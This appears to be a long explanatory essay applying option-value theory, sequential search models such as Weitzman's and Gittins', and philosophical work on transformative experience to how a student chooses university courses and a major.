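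For white urban men in the United States in 1939, the usual method put the return to high school at about 14 per cent. College returned about 9 per cent, 4 points more than the alternative investment. It cost 2.7 times as much as high school, and about 24 per cent of high school graduates completed it. The option to complete college therefore added 4 × 2.7 × 0.24, or about 2.6 points, to the return to high school. The option to attend college without finishing added another 0.8 points, bringing the total to 17.4 per cent. Counting later options in the same way raised the return to elementary school from 35 to 54 per cent, or to about 47 when Weisbrod allowed for the delay before the later returns arrive.

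Weisbrod pointed out that these options cannot have a negative value as long as the graduate does not have to use them. He compared them to a discount on a replacement machine, which a buyer can let lapse. But his formula gives the largest option value to a pupil who is certain to go to college, even though that pupil gains nothing from being able to decide later. Weisbrod was measuring what one stage of schooling makes possible at the next, whereas economists now usually use the term "option value" more narrowly.

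He also described a "hedging" option. A person with a broad education can adjust more easily when new technology makes a skill obsolete. He took this as a reason to prefer a general academic curriculum to one that requires early specialization, but he did not estimate the option's value. Economists have since estimated the monetary value of some educational options by fitting models to student records.

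The narrower meaning comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) examined irreversible choices. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model. An owner can develop a piece of land now, develop it in a second period, or preserve it. Development is permanent. The owner does not yet know how valuable the land will be in its natural state, but will find out before the second period begins.

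Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, compared the average benefits as if the owner would learn nothing before the second period. Option value is what the owner gains by allowing for that learning:

option value = E[max of the options] − max of E[each option]

where E means the probability-weighted average. It is the same subtraction as in Good's theorem, and it cannot be negative for the same reason.

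The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment in a 1994 book. Suppose a firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Dixit and Pindyck define option value as how much more the investment opportunity is worth if the firm can postpone its decision than if it must decide now or never. A firm that builds now gives up this value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* quotes Dixit and Pindyck as saying that the firm should count this loss as part of the cost of building. Fisher proved that their option value and the environmental one are equal. Postponing a decision is valuable only if the person will learn something in the meantime, and the new information has no value unless she can still act on it.

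The student can use Dixit and Pindyck's rule. If she must settle on one subject for good, she does best with economics, at 60. If she can start in biology and leave at a cost of 10, she expects 66, so the option to decide later is worth 6 points to her. Suppose the economics department offers a scholarship to students who commit to it this term. The scholarship would have to be worth more than 6 points to her before she should accept. She need not be risk-averse for any of this to hold. (Environmental economists also used "option value" for an older concept that does depend on attitudes to risk and can be negative, which is why Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value".)

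Choosing courses differs from the land problem because a student can learn some of what she needs to know only by taking a course. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about development arrives with time, whatever the owner does. A student can learn some things by waiting, such as which industries are hiring when she graduates, but not whether she likes biology. If she spends a year on economics to keep her options open, she will know no more about biology than when she started. The option value comes from trying a subject she is unsure about while she can still drop it.

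### Tastes she cannot list

The room-mate could name the three subjects she might come to want, but many first-year students could not, because they have never encountered subjects such as linguistics or materials science and have no idea what it would be like to enjoy them. They may still feel it would be unwise to fill every place in the timetable.

*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's account to people who cannot list what might happen but can still consider how well off they might be. A student with no concept of linguistics can allow that some subject she has not thought of may suit her better than history does. Her ranking of menus then shows how seriously she takes that possibility.

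Kreps had shown that a person who values flexibility chooses as if she had a list of possible tastes, but more than one list could usually explain the same choices. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three items, which could be history, economics and physics. Suppose a student ranks menus only by how many subjects they contain. She may have three possible tastes, each with one favourite and no preference between the other two subjects, or three that each have a definite first, second and third choice. With suitable utilities, both lists produce the same ranking of menus.

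Dekel and colleagues solved this by letting menus include lotteries, such as a draw that gives a student an equal chance of a place in economics or in history. If a menu already offers history for certain and a draw between economics and physics, a student who will care only about getting her favourite subject gains nothing from adding a draw between economics and history. But if she may come to rank economics first, history second and physics last, she would want that draw, so her choices between menus reveal which list of possible future tastes she has. Dekel and colleagues proved that this list is essentially unique under mild conditions, mainly that she does not care whether she may also pick at random from a menu. In their sense, a person who is more uncertain about her future tastes has a longer list.

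This supports leaving room for unknown subjects, but it doesn't tell a student how much room to leave. The result starts from her own ranking of menus and shows that it is coherent. The theory can represent her equally well whether she would give up 1, 5 or 20 points for a free elective. Dekel and colleagues also decline to say whether such a person really foresees her possible tastes or only behaves as if she did.

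Ahn and Sarver show how her later choices can help to answer that question, by comparing the options a person would give something up to keep with those she goes on to choose. If a student would have given up nothing to keep linguistics open, but her college offers it anyway and she takes it because she prefers it, she had overlooked a taste that she turned out to have. Another student may give something up every year to keep subjects open that she never takes, which suggests that she expects tastes she will not have. One student's record is too short to prove much, since an option with a 0.3 chance of use will usually go unused. She can still look back at the subjects she kept open at school and count how many she went on to use.

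Students choose courses repeatedly. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj 2018) gives the example of an undergraduate who picks classes every year while learning about herself and the job market from grades, teachers' comments and internships. At the end of some year, which varies by student, she stops learning about her tastes, but her beliefs about jobs keep changing until she graduates. Once her tastes have settled, keeping a subject open is worthwhile only because she may still learn more about work.

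### The case against hoarding options

Keeping subjects open takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. If the work of taking calculus sets the room-mate back 10 points, she gains only 2 overall. A second subject that she has a 2 per cent chance of preferring by 40 points would add 0.8, which is hardly worth a term's work. Kreps's formula already allows for this, since she subtracts the burden of the work from the value of the longer menu. But a student who approves each small option separately can easily end up with a timetable full of them.

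She may also be able to wait and take calculus next year, once she knows what she wants. Suppose this would disrupt her timetable more, so that she would lose 15 points instead of 10. She would need calculus only three times in ten, so her expected loss is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. That leaves her with 85.5 on average, compared with 80 if she takes calculus now. Taking it now is better only if a late start would lose her more than about 33 points. How much she would lose depends on the subject. A student who begins the calculus sequence a year late may not be able to finish a physics degree on time, and then waiting could lose her the whole 40. If she can meet a requirement in a single term at any point, she has little reason to do it early.

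Options are also worth less when they resemble one another. Suppose economics and physics had separate prerequisites, and the room-mate expects that if she wants one of them, the other will be worth 80 to her instead of 50. Opening economics alone raises the value of her menu from 78 to 89, and opening physics as well raises it only to 90. She would do better to keep open one or two subjects that are unlike history than several that are like each other.

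A second complaint is that people never use most of the options they give something up to keep. Of 100 students like the room-mate, 70 will major in history and not need calculus. That by itself does not mean they were wrong to take it, just as a homeowner is not wrong to buy insurance because the house never burns down. The other 30 gain 40 points each, which averages 12 over the whole group. But in Ahn and Sarver's model, an option that a person would never use in any circumstances adds nothing to a menu, so availability has no value for its own sake.

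The complaint is stronger if students overestimate how often they will use their options. In the undergraduate essay *Optionality and Career Choice*, Shah argues that they do, and that many take generic degrees and prestigious generic jobs as a result. He relies on the "optimizer's curse": the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, because error helped make it the highest. A path that a student chose because it seemed to keep many options open therefore probably keeps open fewer than she thinks. Shah concludes that she should pursue the specific thing she cares about now.

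That conclusion doesn't follow from the curse alone, because the curse applies just as much to the specific path. If she picked marine biology because it had the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high as well. The remedy is to lower all the estimates, and the least reliable ones most. Shah's argument then works only if her estimates of future flexibility are less reliable than her estimates of particular subjects. They often will be, because she can sit in on a biology lecture but can't sample the choices she will face in five years. In laboratory experiments, people have also paid more to keep options open than those options were worth.

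The most serious objection is that some people are better off with fewer options. Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse because a person can ignore the extra items, and Savage thought free evidence was never harmful for much the same reason. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption and give three reasons why a person might want a smaller menu. She may expect to give in to temptation, other people may treat her better if she has committed herself, or she may find a long list hard to think about.

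Temptation is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a student wants to take economics next term, which is worth 60 to her, but expects to be tired on registration day. If an easy course worth 45 is also on offer, there is a 0.4 chance that she will take it instead. The menu with both courses is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 45 = 54, which is 6 less than economics alone. Dekel and colleagues' version of the formula can describe this because it lets some possible tastes count against a menu, so an item that appeals to her only when she is tired and tempted makes the menu worse. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of temptation, the easy course can hurt her even if she resists it, because resisting takes effort.

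But she has reason to bind herself only against the easy course. Committing to an economics major would also rule out history and biology, which do not tempt her in this way and which she may later want. She could instead register for economics early, while she still wants it, or ask an adviser to refuse her the easy course. The same person can want flexibility in some respects and commitment in others, and Dekel and colleagues prove that her ranking of menus shows which circumstances call for each.

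A professor may take on only declared majors as research assistants, or a department may reserve its small classes for them. A student who keeps her options open then loses such opportunities, and she should compare that loss with her option value, as she would with the scholarship. If the assistantship is worth 10 points and her option value is 6, she should declare.

A student overwhelmed by a catalogue of several hundred courses can shorten the list before comparing courses in detail. She loses little by dropping a subject that closely resembles another on her list, as the example of economics and physics showed, or one that she could still add later without much difficulty. She should be slower to drop an unfamiliar subject whose prerequisites start this year.

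## How long to explore before specializing

A student who tries several subjects learns more about which one suits her, but every course in a subject she later drops is one fewer in the subject she keeps. At some point she has to specialize, taking most of her courses in one subject from then on. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) presents a simple model of when she should specialize.

In his model a degree consists of N courses. The student takes n courses in each of k subjects, then picks one of them and spends the rest of her degree on it, so she graduates with N − n(k − 1) courses in that subject. Each course adds a unit of subject-specific skill, which pays mainly in work related to the subject. It also gives her a noisy signal of her match quality there. Her wage is

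wage = a × match quality + b × courses in the chosen subject

where a and b are what employers pay for a unit of each. Malamud notes that he would get similar predictions if match quality also covered things other than pay, such as enjoyment.

A course in economics builds a student's skill in the subject and also teaches her how well it suits her. She gives up skill in economics only when she explores another subject. If she already knew how well each subject suited her, she would have no reason to delay specializing, as the economist Yoram Weiss showed in 1971.

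### What a few courses reveal

Before she starts, the student thinks of her match quality in each subject as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ₀². Each course shows her the true figure plus an error with variance σ². Suppose she has taken n courses in a subject and their signals average x̄. Bayes's rule then gives

posterior mean = (μ/σ₀² + n x̄/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n/σ²)

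The posterior mean is her new estimate, a weighted average of her earlier estimate and what she has seen since. The posterior variance measures how unsure she still is. Since she has taken the same number of courses in every subject, she should specialize in the one with the highest posterior mean.

Malamud's simulations use two subjects and 21 courses, with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 25 and an error variance of 100. The typical error in one course is twice as large as the typical difference between a subject and the average. After a student takes two biology courses, her posterior variance is 1/(0.04 + 0.02), or 16.7, and she puts a weight of one third on the average signal from those courses. If that average is 6, her estimate is 2. After six courses the variance is 10, the weight is 0.6, and the same average gives an estimate of 3.6.

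She can work out in advance how much this will improve her choice. Before she takes any courses, the variance of her future estimate is the prior variance minus the posterior variance. With two courses in each subject, that is 25 − 16.7 = 8.3, a standard deviation of 2.89. The higher of two independent draws from the same bell curve is on average 1/√π, about 0.564, standard deviations above the mean, so she can expect a match quality of 0.564 × 2.89 = 1.63 in the subject she picks. With six courses in each, the standard deviation is √15 = 3.87 and the expected match quality is 2.19. If she knew her match quality in both subjects exactly, the expected value would be 2.82.

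| Courses in each subject before specializing | Expected match quality in the chosen subject | Courses in the chosen subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 19 |
| 4 | 1.99 | 17 |
| 6 | 2.19 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 11 |

A single course in each subject brings more than half the benefit of ten. Moving from two courses to six adds only 0.56 units of match quality and takes away four courses of skill, so it pays only if a unit of match quality is worth more than 4/0.56, or about 7.2, courses. (Malamud puts skill on a different scale in his simulations, so his own break-even point is a different number.)

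That condition is hard to meet. The standard deviation of match quality is 5 units, so a subject that suited her one standard deviation better than average would have to be worth as much to her as 36 extra courses, in a degree of only 21. But in the wage formula, the nineteenth course in a subject is no less useful than the first. If later courses add less, she loses less by giving up the last four, and specializing late compares better than it does in this calculation.

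At a ratio of exactly 7.2, specializing after two courses in each subject is as good as specializing after six, but specializing after four is better than either. This student therefore does worse at a university that imposes either date on everyone than at one that lets her choose. Malamud concludes that letting people choose should be best, provided they know enough to experiment productively. He also cites the sociologist Martin Trow's complaint that American undergraduates, who have this freedom, often experiment too much and end up with incoherent programmes.

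The number of subjects matters too. Malamud proves that the best n rises with the relative pay for match quality and falls as k grows, because each extra round uses up k − 1 courses in subjects the student will drop. Suppose she sets aside six courses for exploring. With the same variances, she could use them like this:

| Plan | Expected match quality | Courses in the chosen subject |
|---|---|---|
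| Two subjects, three courses in each | 1.85 | 18 |
| Three subjects, two courses in each | 2.44 | 17 |
| Six subjects, one course in each | 2.83 | 16 |

Replacing the third course in two subjects with two courses in a new one is worthwhile if a unit of match quality is worth more than about 1.7 courses, a much lower threshold than 7.2. This holds only if all the subjects looked equally promising at the start. A sixth subject that she expects to dislike would add much less.

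Malamud then lets students leave their subject when they start work. A student who specialized after two courses in each subject has 19 courses in her own and 2 in the other, so she gives up 17 courses of skill by switching. A student who specialized after six in each gives up only 9. But early specializers choose the wrong subject more often, so they gain more from being able to switch. This narrows the advantage of specializing late when match quality pays well. Malamud could not work out the net effect algebraically, but his simulations suggest that late specialization is still better if match quality pays enough. He then tested the model on graduates from England, where students specialize early, and Scotland, where they specialize late.

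### Which subject to try first

In Malamud's model, the student samples every subject equally before she decides anything. Most students can take subjects one after another and stop when they find a good one, so the order matters. Weitzman's rule is to try the subject with the highest reservation price first. If a trial takes 4 points off the student's score, biology's reservation price is 80. Economics needs no trial, so its reservation price is its score, 60. She therefore tries biology first, although its average score is only 54.

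Under Weitzman's stopping rule, she stops exploring once the best subject she has found is worth more than the reservation price of every subject she has not tried. If biology suits her, it is worth 90 and she stops. If it does not, her best subject is economics at 60. Psychology, which is equally likely to be worth 70 or 50, is then just worth trying because its reservation price is 62. This plan gives her 68.6 points on average, compared with 67 if she starts with psychology. How bad biology is when it does not suit her does not affect the order in which she should try subjects, because she can take economics instead.

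A student who always picks the trial that would help most if it were her last can do worse than one who plans ahead. Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in *The Gittins Index*. Applied to subjects, it has one familiar subject worth 10 and two unfamiliar ones, each of which takes 1 point to try. The safer one is equally likely to be worth 14 or 0. The riskier one has a one in five chance of being worth 18 and is otherwise worth 0. If she has room for only one trial, she should try the safer subject, which gives her 11 on average against 10.6. If she has room for two, she should start with the riskier one, for an average of 11.4 against 11.3. If she started with the safer subject and it turned out to be worth 14, she would stop without finding out whether the other was worth 18. If she starts with the riskier subject and it turns out to be worth 0, she can still try the safer one. The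 difference is small in this example, but in others it can be arbitrarily large.

Weitzman's reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index, which rates each uncertain option by the certain one that would be equally attractive. Scully and Terenin explain that an index of this kind is still optimal when people learn an option's worth in stages, as students do with a subject over several courses. The Gittins index was developed for the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. *The Major Decision* treats the choice between broad and specialized study as a problem of the same type.

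### An index for every subject

Alon and Fershtman (2023), in *What to Study and When*, apply the idea to a whole education. In each period, a student either studies one subject or graduates in a subject of her choice. In the simplest version, she either masters the new material, which adds a unit of skill, or gains nothing. Her chance of success depends on an ability she does not know, and she estimates it by her share of successes so far. A student with no experience of a subject might begin as if she had already succeeded once and failed once.

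In the model, each subject has an index, which is what it would be worth to the student if it were the only subject she could study and she graduated at the best time. She studies whichever subject has the highest index, and graduates when the best time for that subject arrives.

Suppose each period of delay reduces the value of a career by a tenth. A student then does best to graduate once she has nine periods on record in a subject, including the two imaginary ones. With one success and one failure on record, she has 1 unit of skill and expects to succeed half the time, so after seven more periods she can expect to have 4.5 units. The seven-period delay reduces their value to 4.5 × 0.9⁷, or 2.15. The index is therefore 2.15 times what her skill is worth today, and Alon and Fershtman call this multiple the educational markup. It is 1.59 with three periods on record, 1.18 with five and 1.01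 with eight, and it reaches 1 when she graduates.

Students in this model mostly switch early because the markup falls. If a student fails in her first period of biology, the biology index drops from 2.15 to 1.59, and she moves to economics if the economics index is still 2.15. If she succeeds, the biology index rises to 3.19 and she stays. A failure after seven periods lowers the index by less than 3 per cent.

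Alon and Fershtman describe the markup as the option value of continuing to study the subject, including the value of what the student will learn about herself. In this formula, though, the markup is only the expected growth in skill minus the loss from delay. The best graduation date depends on how many periods she has studied, not on her results, so if biology were the only subject, new information about it could not change her choice.

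The index also leaves out her fallback, so the rule is not always optimal, although Alon and Fershtman present it as such. Suppose she is ready to graduate in economics, worth 2.2, and biology's index is 2.15. Under the rule, she graduates in economics at once. But she could study biology for one period, continue if she succeeds, and graduate in economics if she fails, which is worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 3.19 + 0.5 × 2.2), or about 2.42. Weitzman's method scores biology against a guaranteed alternative that she keeps while she tries it, and gives biology an index above 2.6. Comparing separate indices can still be optimal, as the published version, *A dynamic Roy model of academic specialization* (2025), maintains, but each index has to count the fallback.

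With that caution, the simulations indicate roughly how much such a student explores. Alon and Fershtman had 100,000 simulated students choose among three subjects that looked alike at the start. The students spent 61 per cent of their study time on the subject they graduated in, and 56 per cent ended up in the subject where they had the most ability, compared with a third if they had guessed. Average ability in the chosen subject was 42 per cent above the population's, and would have been 81 per cent above if everyone had found their best subject. The students would probably have explored somewhat more if they had used an index that counted the fallback.

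Trying a subject also builds skill in it, which makes a student more likely to choose it later. In a second simulation by Alon and Fershtman, 18.2 per cent of students chose science, technology, engineering or mathematics when no course was required. Requiring one such course at the start of the first year raised the share to 23 per cent, but requiring it at the start of the final year added only 0.6 points. When first-year students received the information from the course without the skill, the share rose only to 19.6 per cent, so most of the effect came from the skill. A student who tries biology first should therefore expect to lean towards it afterwards, even if another subject would have suited her just as well.

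### What changes the answer

All of these models start by assuming that skill in one subject is useless in another. In Malamud's example, if half the skill from a dropped course carried over, moving from two to six courses in each subject would lose two courses' worth of skill instead of four, and the break-even ratio would fall from 7.2 to 3.6. Alon and Fershtman extend their model to skills that help one another, and find that a student should begin with any skill, such as basic mathematics, whose general usefulness grows fast enough to make up for the delay. She should also study more broadly if she is less sure which skills employers will want.

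How much a student needs breadth depends partly on her career. Silos and Smith (2015), in *Human capital portfolios*, found that Americans with more varied college credits earned more if they later changed occupation, while those with specialized credits did better if they stayed in one kind of job. The cost of changing occupation also varies with the field of study in the model of *Field Choice, Skill Specificity, and Labor Market Disruptions*.

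A course in one subject can also tell a student something about another. For example, a student who struggles with the algebra in economics learns that physics may be hard too. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things equal, one should first try the option that reveals most about the rest, but he knew of no simple rule for doing so. His own rule assumes that each option reveals nothing about the others.

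Students also usually know more about some subjects than others. Suppose the student in Malamud's example knows exactly how well economics suits her, and expects biology to suit her equally well but is unsure. Two exploratory courses in each subject would give her an expected gain in match quality of 1.15, while four in biology would give her 1.41. Under either plan, she would take an average of 19 courses in her final subject. A course in a subject she already understands is a poor way to explore, though it may be a good way to build skill. Our first student, who has already spent two years on economics at school, is in this position.

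Risk aversion matters little while the student still has a subject to fall back on. With square-root utility, her reservation price for biology falls only from 80 to 79.8, because if biology doesn't suit her, she can return to economics having lost only a little time. Risk aversion matters more when she has to commit while still unsure. Malamud points out that a cautious student may then choose the subject she knows better even if another has a higher posterior mean. She would also be slower to switch afterwards, since by then she would know her subject far better than the alternatives.

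Prerequisites can upset Weitzman's order, because a dull introductory course may be the only way into an excellent advanced one. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues, 2020) shows how to adjust the rule. If each course has at most one immediate prerequisite, the student can still give each course a threshold and always take the available course with the highest one, but the threshold has to account for the later courses that course makes available.

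Suppose she must take a chemistry course before she can find out whether biology suits her, and that chemistry also takes 4 points off her score and is otherwise no use to her. The two courses then act as a single trial that takes off 8 points. Its reservation price solves 0.4 × (90 − z) = 8, which gives 70, still above economics. A second such prerequisite would lower it to 60, and biology would no longer be worth trying. If chemistry instead showed her for certain whether she would like biology, she would take the biology course only four times in ten, and the reservation price would rise from 70 to 76.

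When a course can require two or more others, Boodaghians and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every large problem of this kind quickly, and they doubt that one exists. The best order may also depend on what the student learns as she takes courses. If she is weighing ten or so courses, she could still have a computer check every combination, but she can't rely on a simple ranking to be right.

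Deadlines push a student towards safer trials. In Scully and Terenin's example, the long shot should come first when there is time for two trials, but should not be tried at all when there is time for only one. Weitzman's rule can therefore mislead a student who has one free place left before she must declare a major. If she can try only three of ten subjects, she has to choose the best set of three by some means other than reservation prices, then try them in order of reservation price.

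She may also run out of time to try a subject at all, and universities often let students major in subjects they have never studied. Weitzman assumed that nobody can accept an option without inspecting it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops this assumption and finds that both the order of trials and the time to stop may change. If the student gave biology a 0.9 chance of suiting her, committing to it untried would be worth 84 points on average. Trying it first would be worth 83 if the trial took 4 points and left economics as a fallback, so she should skip the trial. At a chance of 0.8 the figures are 78 and 80, so she should take it.

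## When a course changes what the student values

Every calculation so far has assumed that biology either suits the student or does not, and that a course only shows her which. Kreps's menus rest on a similar assumption, since the chance that the room-mate will want history, economics or physics does not depend on what she studies in the meantime. Some preferences are discovered in this way. A student who cannot bear the smell of a dissecting room, for example, had that aversion before she enrolled. But a course can also create a taste that the student did not have, and economists and philosophers have found these formed preferences much harder to fit into a theory of choice.

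The organization theorist James March (1978) argued in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* that rational choice requires guessing both what will happen and what the chooser will want by then. Theorists had done a good deal to allow for people's limited ability to guess what will happen, but much less to allow for their limited ability to guess what they will want. March also thought that people often choose actions and preferences together, acting partly to find or build tastes they do not yet have.

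### Why the earlier sums no longer work

A trial course that showed for certain whether biology suited our student was worth 12 points, because 40 of every 100 students like her gained 30 points each by switching to biology. Now suppose the course also causes 15 of the other 60 students to love biology. After the course, 55 students rate biology at 90 and continue with it, so by their later scores the course is worth 0.55 × 30 = 16.5 points.

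By their earlier scores, the 15 converts have switched from a subject worth 60 points to one worth 30. Averaged over the whole group, this loss is 4.5 points, which reduces the value of the course to 7.5. If a student could use the same place in the timetable for something worth 10 points, they should skip the course according to the earlier scores but take it according to the later ones.

Bayes's rule does not help her choose between the two figures. Evidence alone would leave the average estimate at 0.4, but the share of students who like biology rises from 40 to 55 per cent because the course changes some of them. Good's theorem does not apply either, for the same reason. A student who finds in December that she loves biology may be unable to tell whether she always had the taste.

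### Taking a class in order to like it

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks much of the purpose of a university education is to change what students value. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes Bill, who has never cared for classical music but takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He does not expect this to relax him or impress anyone, and it takes time and money from things he already cares about. He wants to come to love music, though he cannot yet say what is so good about it.

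Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which a person changes herself to serve values she already has. A student who learns more Greek vocabulary to translate faster is cultivating herself, and unlike Bill, she can see in advance exactly what she will gain. The earlier methods treat a student as a well-informed shopper who knows what she wants and compares subjects by how well they supply it. Callard objects that students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, and that a good teacher helps them to "learn to want something".

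Bill cannot be enrolling out of a love of music, because he has none yet. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard proposes that Bill acts on a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value he does not yet fully grasp and includes his awareness that his grasp is poor.

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* compares two students in a music class. Katsafanas (2019) calls them Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Both want a good grade. Brad would be happy to get it without coming to care about music, but Jane would turn down any shortcut that didn't also help her appreciate it. Jane still has to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony, which a music lover would not need to do. In Callard's account, Jane's wish for a good grade and the worth of the music form a single reason with two faces, one that appeals to the person she is now and one that belongs to the person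 she is trying to become.

Katsafanas doubts that such cases need a new kind of reason. He once hated running, but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed pleasures he had missed, and eventually he loved running itself. At each stage he had ordinary reasons to run, and he gained more of them as he changed. Jane can say that people she respects love music and that she would like to understand why. Katsafanas also points out that people rarely understand their own aims completely, and nobody thinks most actions need a special theory because of that.

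A student choosing next term's courses does not need to settle this dispute, because on either view Jane has a reason to enrol now. If Katsafanas is right, she can add her curiosity and her admiration for music lovers to the Carleton worksheet as two more criteria. The worksheet will still miss the pleasure she would later take in music, because she cannot yet score it. Callard accepts that aspiring is not usually the best way to satisfy the preferences a person starts with, so a student who went strictly by her present scores would rarely take the class.

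Callard's history suggests that an undergraduate can aspire with fairly little disruption. She changed her major from physics to classics without feeling that she had broken off her education. She did feel a break when she later moved from a doctorate in classics to one in philosophy, although those two subjects, as she studied them, were much closer than physics and classics.

### When she cannot imagine the outcome

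Bill has a vague idea of what he might gain, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that in some cases a person cannot make even a rough estimate. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) is about whether to have a child, though its argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about color. When she first sees red, she still learns what it is like to see it. Until then she cannot know whether it will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences, and some experiences are both.

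The argument against using expected utility then has three steps.

1. To choose by expected utility, a person needs at least an approximate utility for each outcome.
2. If she is choosing by what an outcome would be like for her, and only the experience can show her that, she has no rational basis for the utility. She is like someone who has to value a lottery ticket without knowing what the prize is.
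3. So she cannot rationally choose for or against it on that basis.

Other decision rules have the same problem. A cautious person might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she needs the utilities to know which outcome that is. In Paul's view, splitting the outcome into "I like it" and "I don't" doesn't help, because she still cannot tell how intense the liking would be. If philosophy were as strange to our student as red is to Mary, she would have no basis for any score she gave to "philosophy suits her".

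Paul's conclusion applies only to choices that depend on what an experience would be like. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can rationally try it for a large cash prize. The argument also doesn't apply to a student who picks law entirely for the salary.

The student could ask people who have already taken the subject, but Paul replies that descriptions do not convey a radically new experience. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she adds the example of Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you consult recommends it, including a friend who was unsure beforehand, but becoming a vampire may have changed what they want. Studying philosophy may have a milder version of this effect on majors who tell a first-year student how glad they are to have chosen it.

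She could also go by statistics instead of her own imagination. If most students with her record who took philosophy were glad of it, she probably will be too. Paul finds this a bizarre way to decide whether to have children, because a woman who had always longed for a child would have to set that longing aside if surveys showed that parents were less happy. *Transformative Decision* (2018) says Paul's main point is that data on large groups do not show how one particular person will respond. That objection is weaker for courses. Few students would find it bizarre to consider how people like them fared, and a group average is a reasonable place to start when a student knows little about herself. But the vampire problem remains, because satisfaction surveys record the opinions of people whom the course may have changed.

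*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, disputes the second step. New experiences usually resemble familiar ones, and the resemblance often gives a person enough partial knowledge to form rational degrees of belief about how much she would like them. A student who has never taken philosophy has still argued about right and wrong, read difficult books and written essays. She might give a philosophy course a 0.3 chance of being worth 30 to her, a 0.4 chance of 60 and a 0.3 chance of 90. The average is 60, and expected utility theory needs nothing more precise. This reply seems right for almost any course, since few subjects are as new to a student as color is to Mary.

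Paul also answers that a person can rationally choose a transformative experience because she values discovery for its own sake and wants new preferences, whatever they turn out to be. Callard objects that this reason would support having a child and emigrating equally well. For our student, it would also support Sanskrit, law and marine biology equally. Wanting to discover something new may give her a reason to leave the subjects she knows, but she needs another reason to choose among the new ones.

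### Big decisions and drifting

Even a student who could predict her new tastes perfectly would have to decide how much they should count. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit raised this problem in the 1980s. In *Opting*, she compares decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. A big decision, in her sense, transforms the core of a person's beliefs and desires and cannot be reversed. The person knows both of these things when she decides, and afterwards she measures her life against the option she rejected. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is a young person talented enough to become either a concert pianist or a mathematician.

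A big decision changes the beliefs and desires a person uses to judge her choices, giving her what Ullmann-Margalit calls a new "rationality base". Nothing obliges the person to judge by the old base or the new one. Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that such people are irrational, because a decision can be irrational only if there is a rational way to make it, and she doubts that there is one here.

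She does suggest a reasonable strategy, which is to break a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. Someone offered a professorship in an unfamiliar country could teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, before deciding. University students already do this when they take one course in a subject before majoring in it.

But small steps can also take a person somewhere she never decided to go. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting, and cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that a series of minor commitments can lock someone into a career. A student may drift into philosophy one elective at a time. Each course is easy to drop, but each may also change her a little, so by the time she decides on a fourth, her values may differ from those she had when she was unsure about the first. If she wrote down a rule before she started, like the one that protected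 her from misreading a trial, it would stop the drift by making her decide only by her earlier tastes. That may defeat the purpose of a course that was supposed to form her tastes.

Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had. He had a child, became boring and was happy. She asks whether he decided rightly, and on whose behalf one could answer.

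### Weighing present against future tastes

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that people should consider both their present values and the values they would later have. He describes Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer and to work as a conservation officer. She now values making her own decisions nearly as much as conforming, so police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and if she joined the police she would probably come to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her as she is. She should therefore choose conservation if she uses only her present values, but the police if she uses only the values she would have in each job.

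Pettigrew treats such a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities its members give it. Leaving past selves aside, and writing w for the weight of the future self, a subject A is worth

V(A) = (1 − w) × (her score for A today) + w × (her score for A after studying it)

Suppose a student rates law at 70 and philosophy at 50 today. Studying law would raise her rating of law to 80, and studying philosophy would raise her rating of philosophy to 90. If her future rating gets weight w and her current rating gets 1 − w, law is worth 70 + 10w and philosophy is worth 50 + 40w. Philosophy is therefore worth more only if w is greater than two-thirds.

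| Weight of the future self | Law | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 70 |
| 0.67 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 82 |
| 1 | 80 | 90 |

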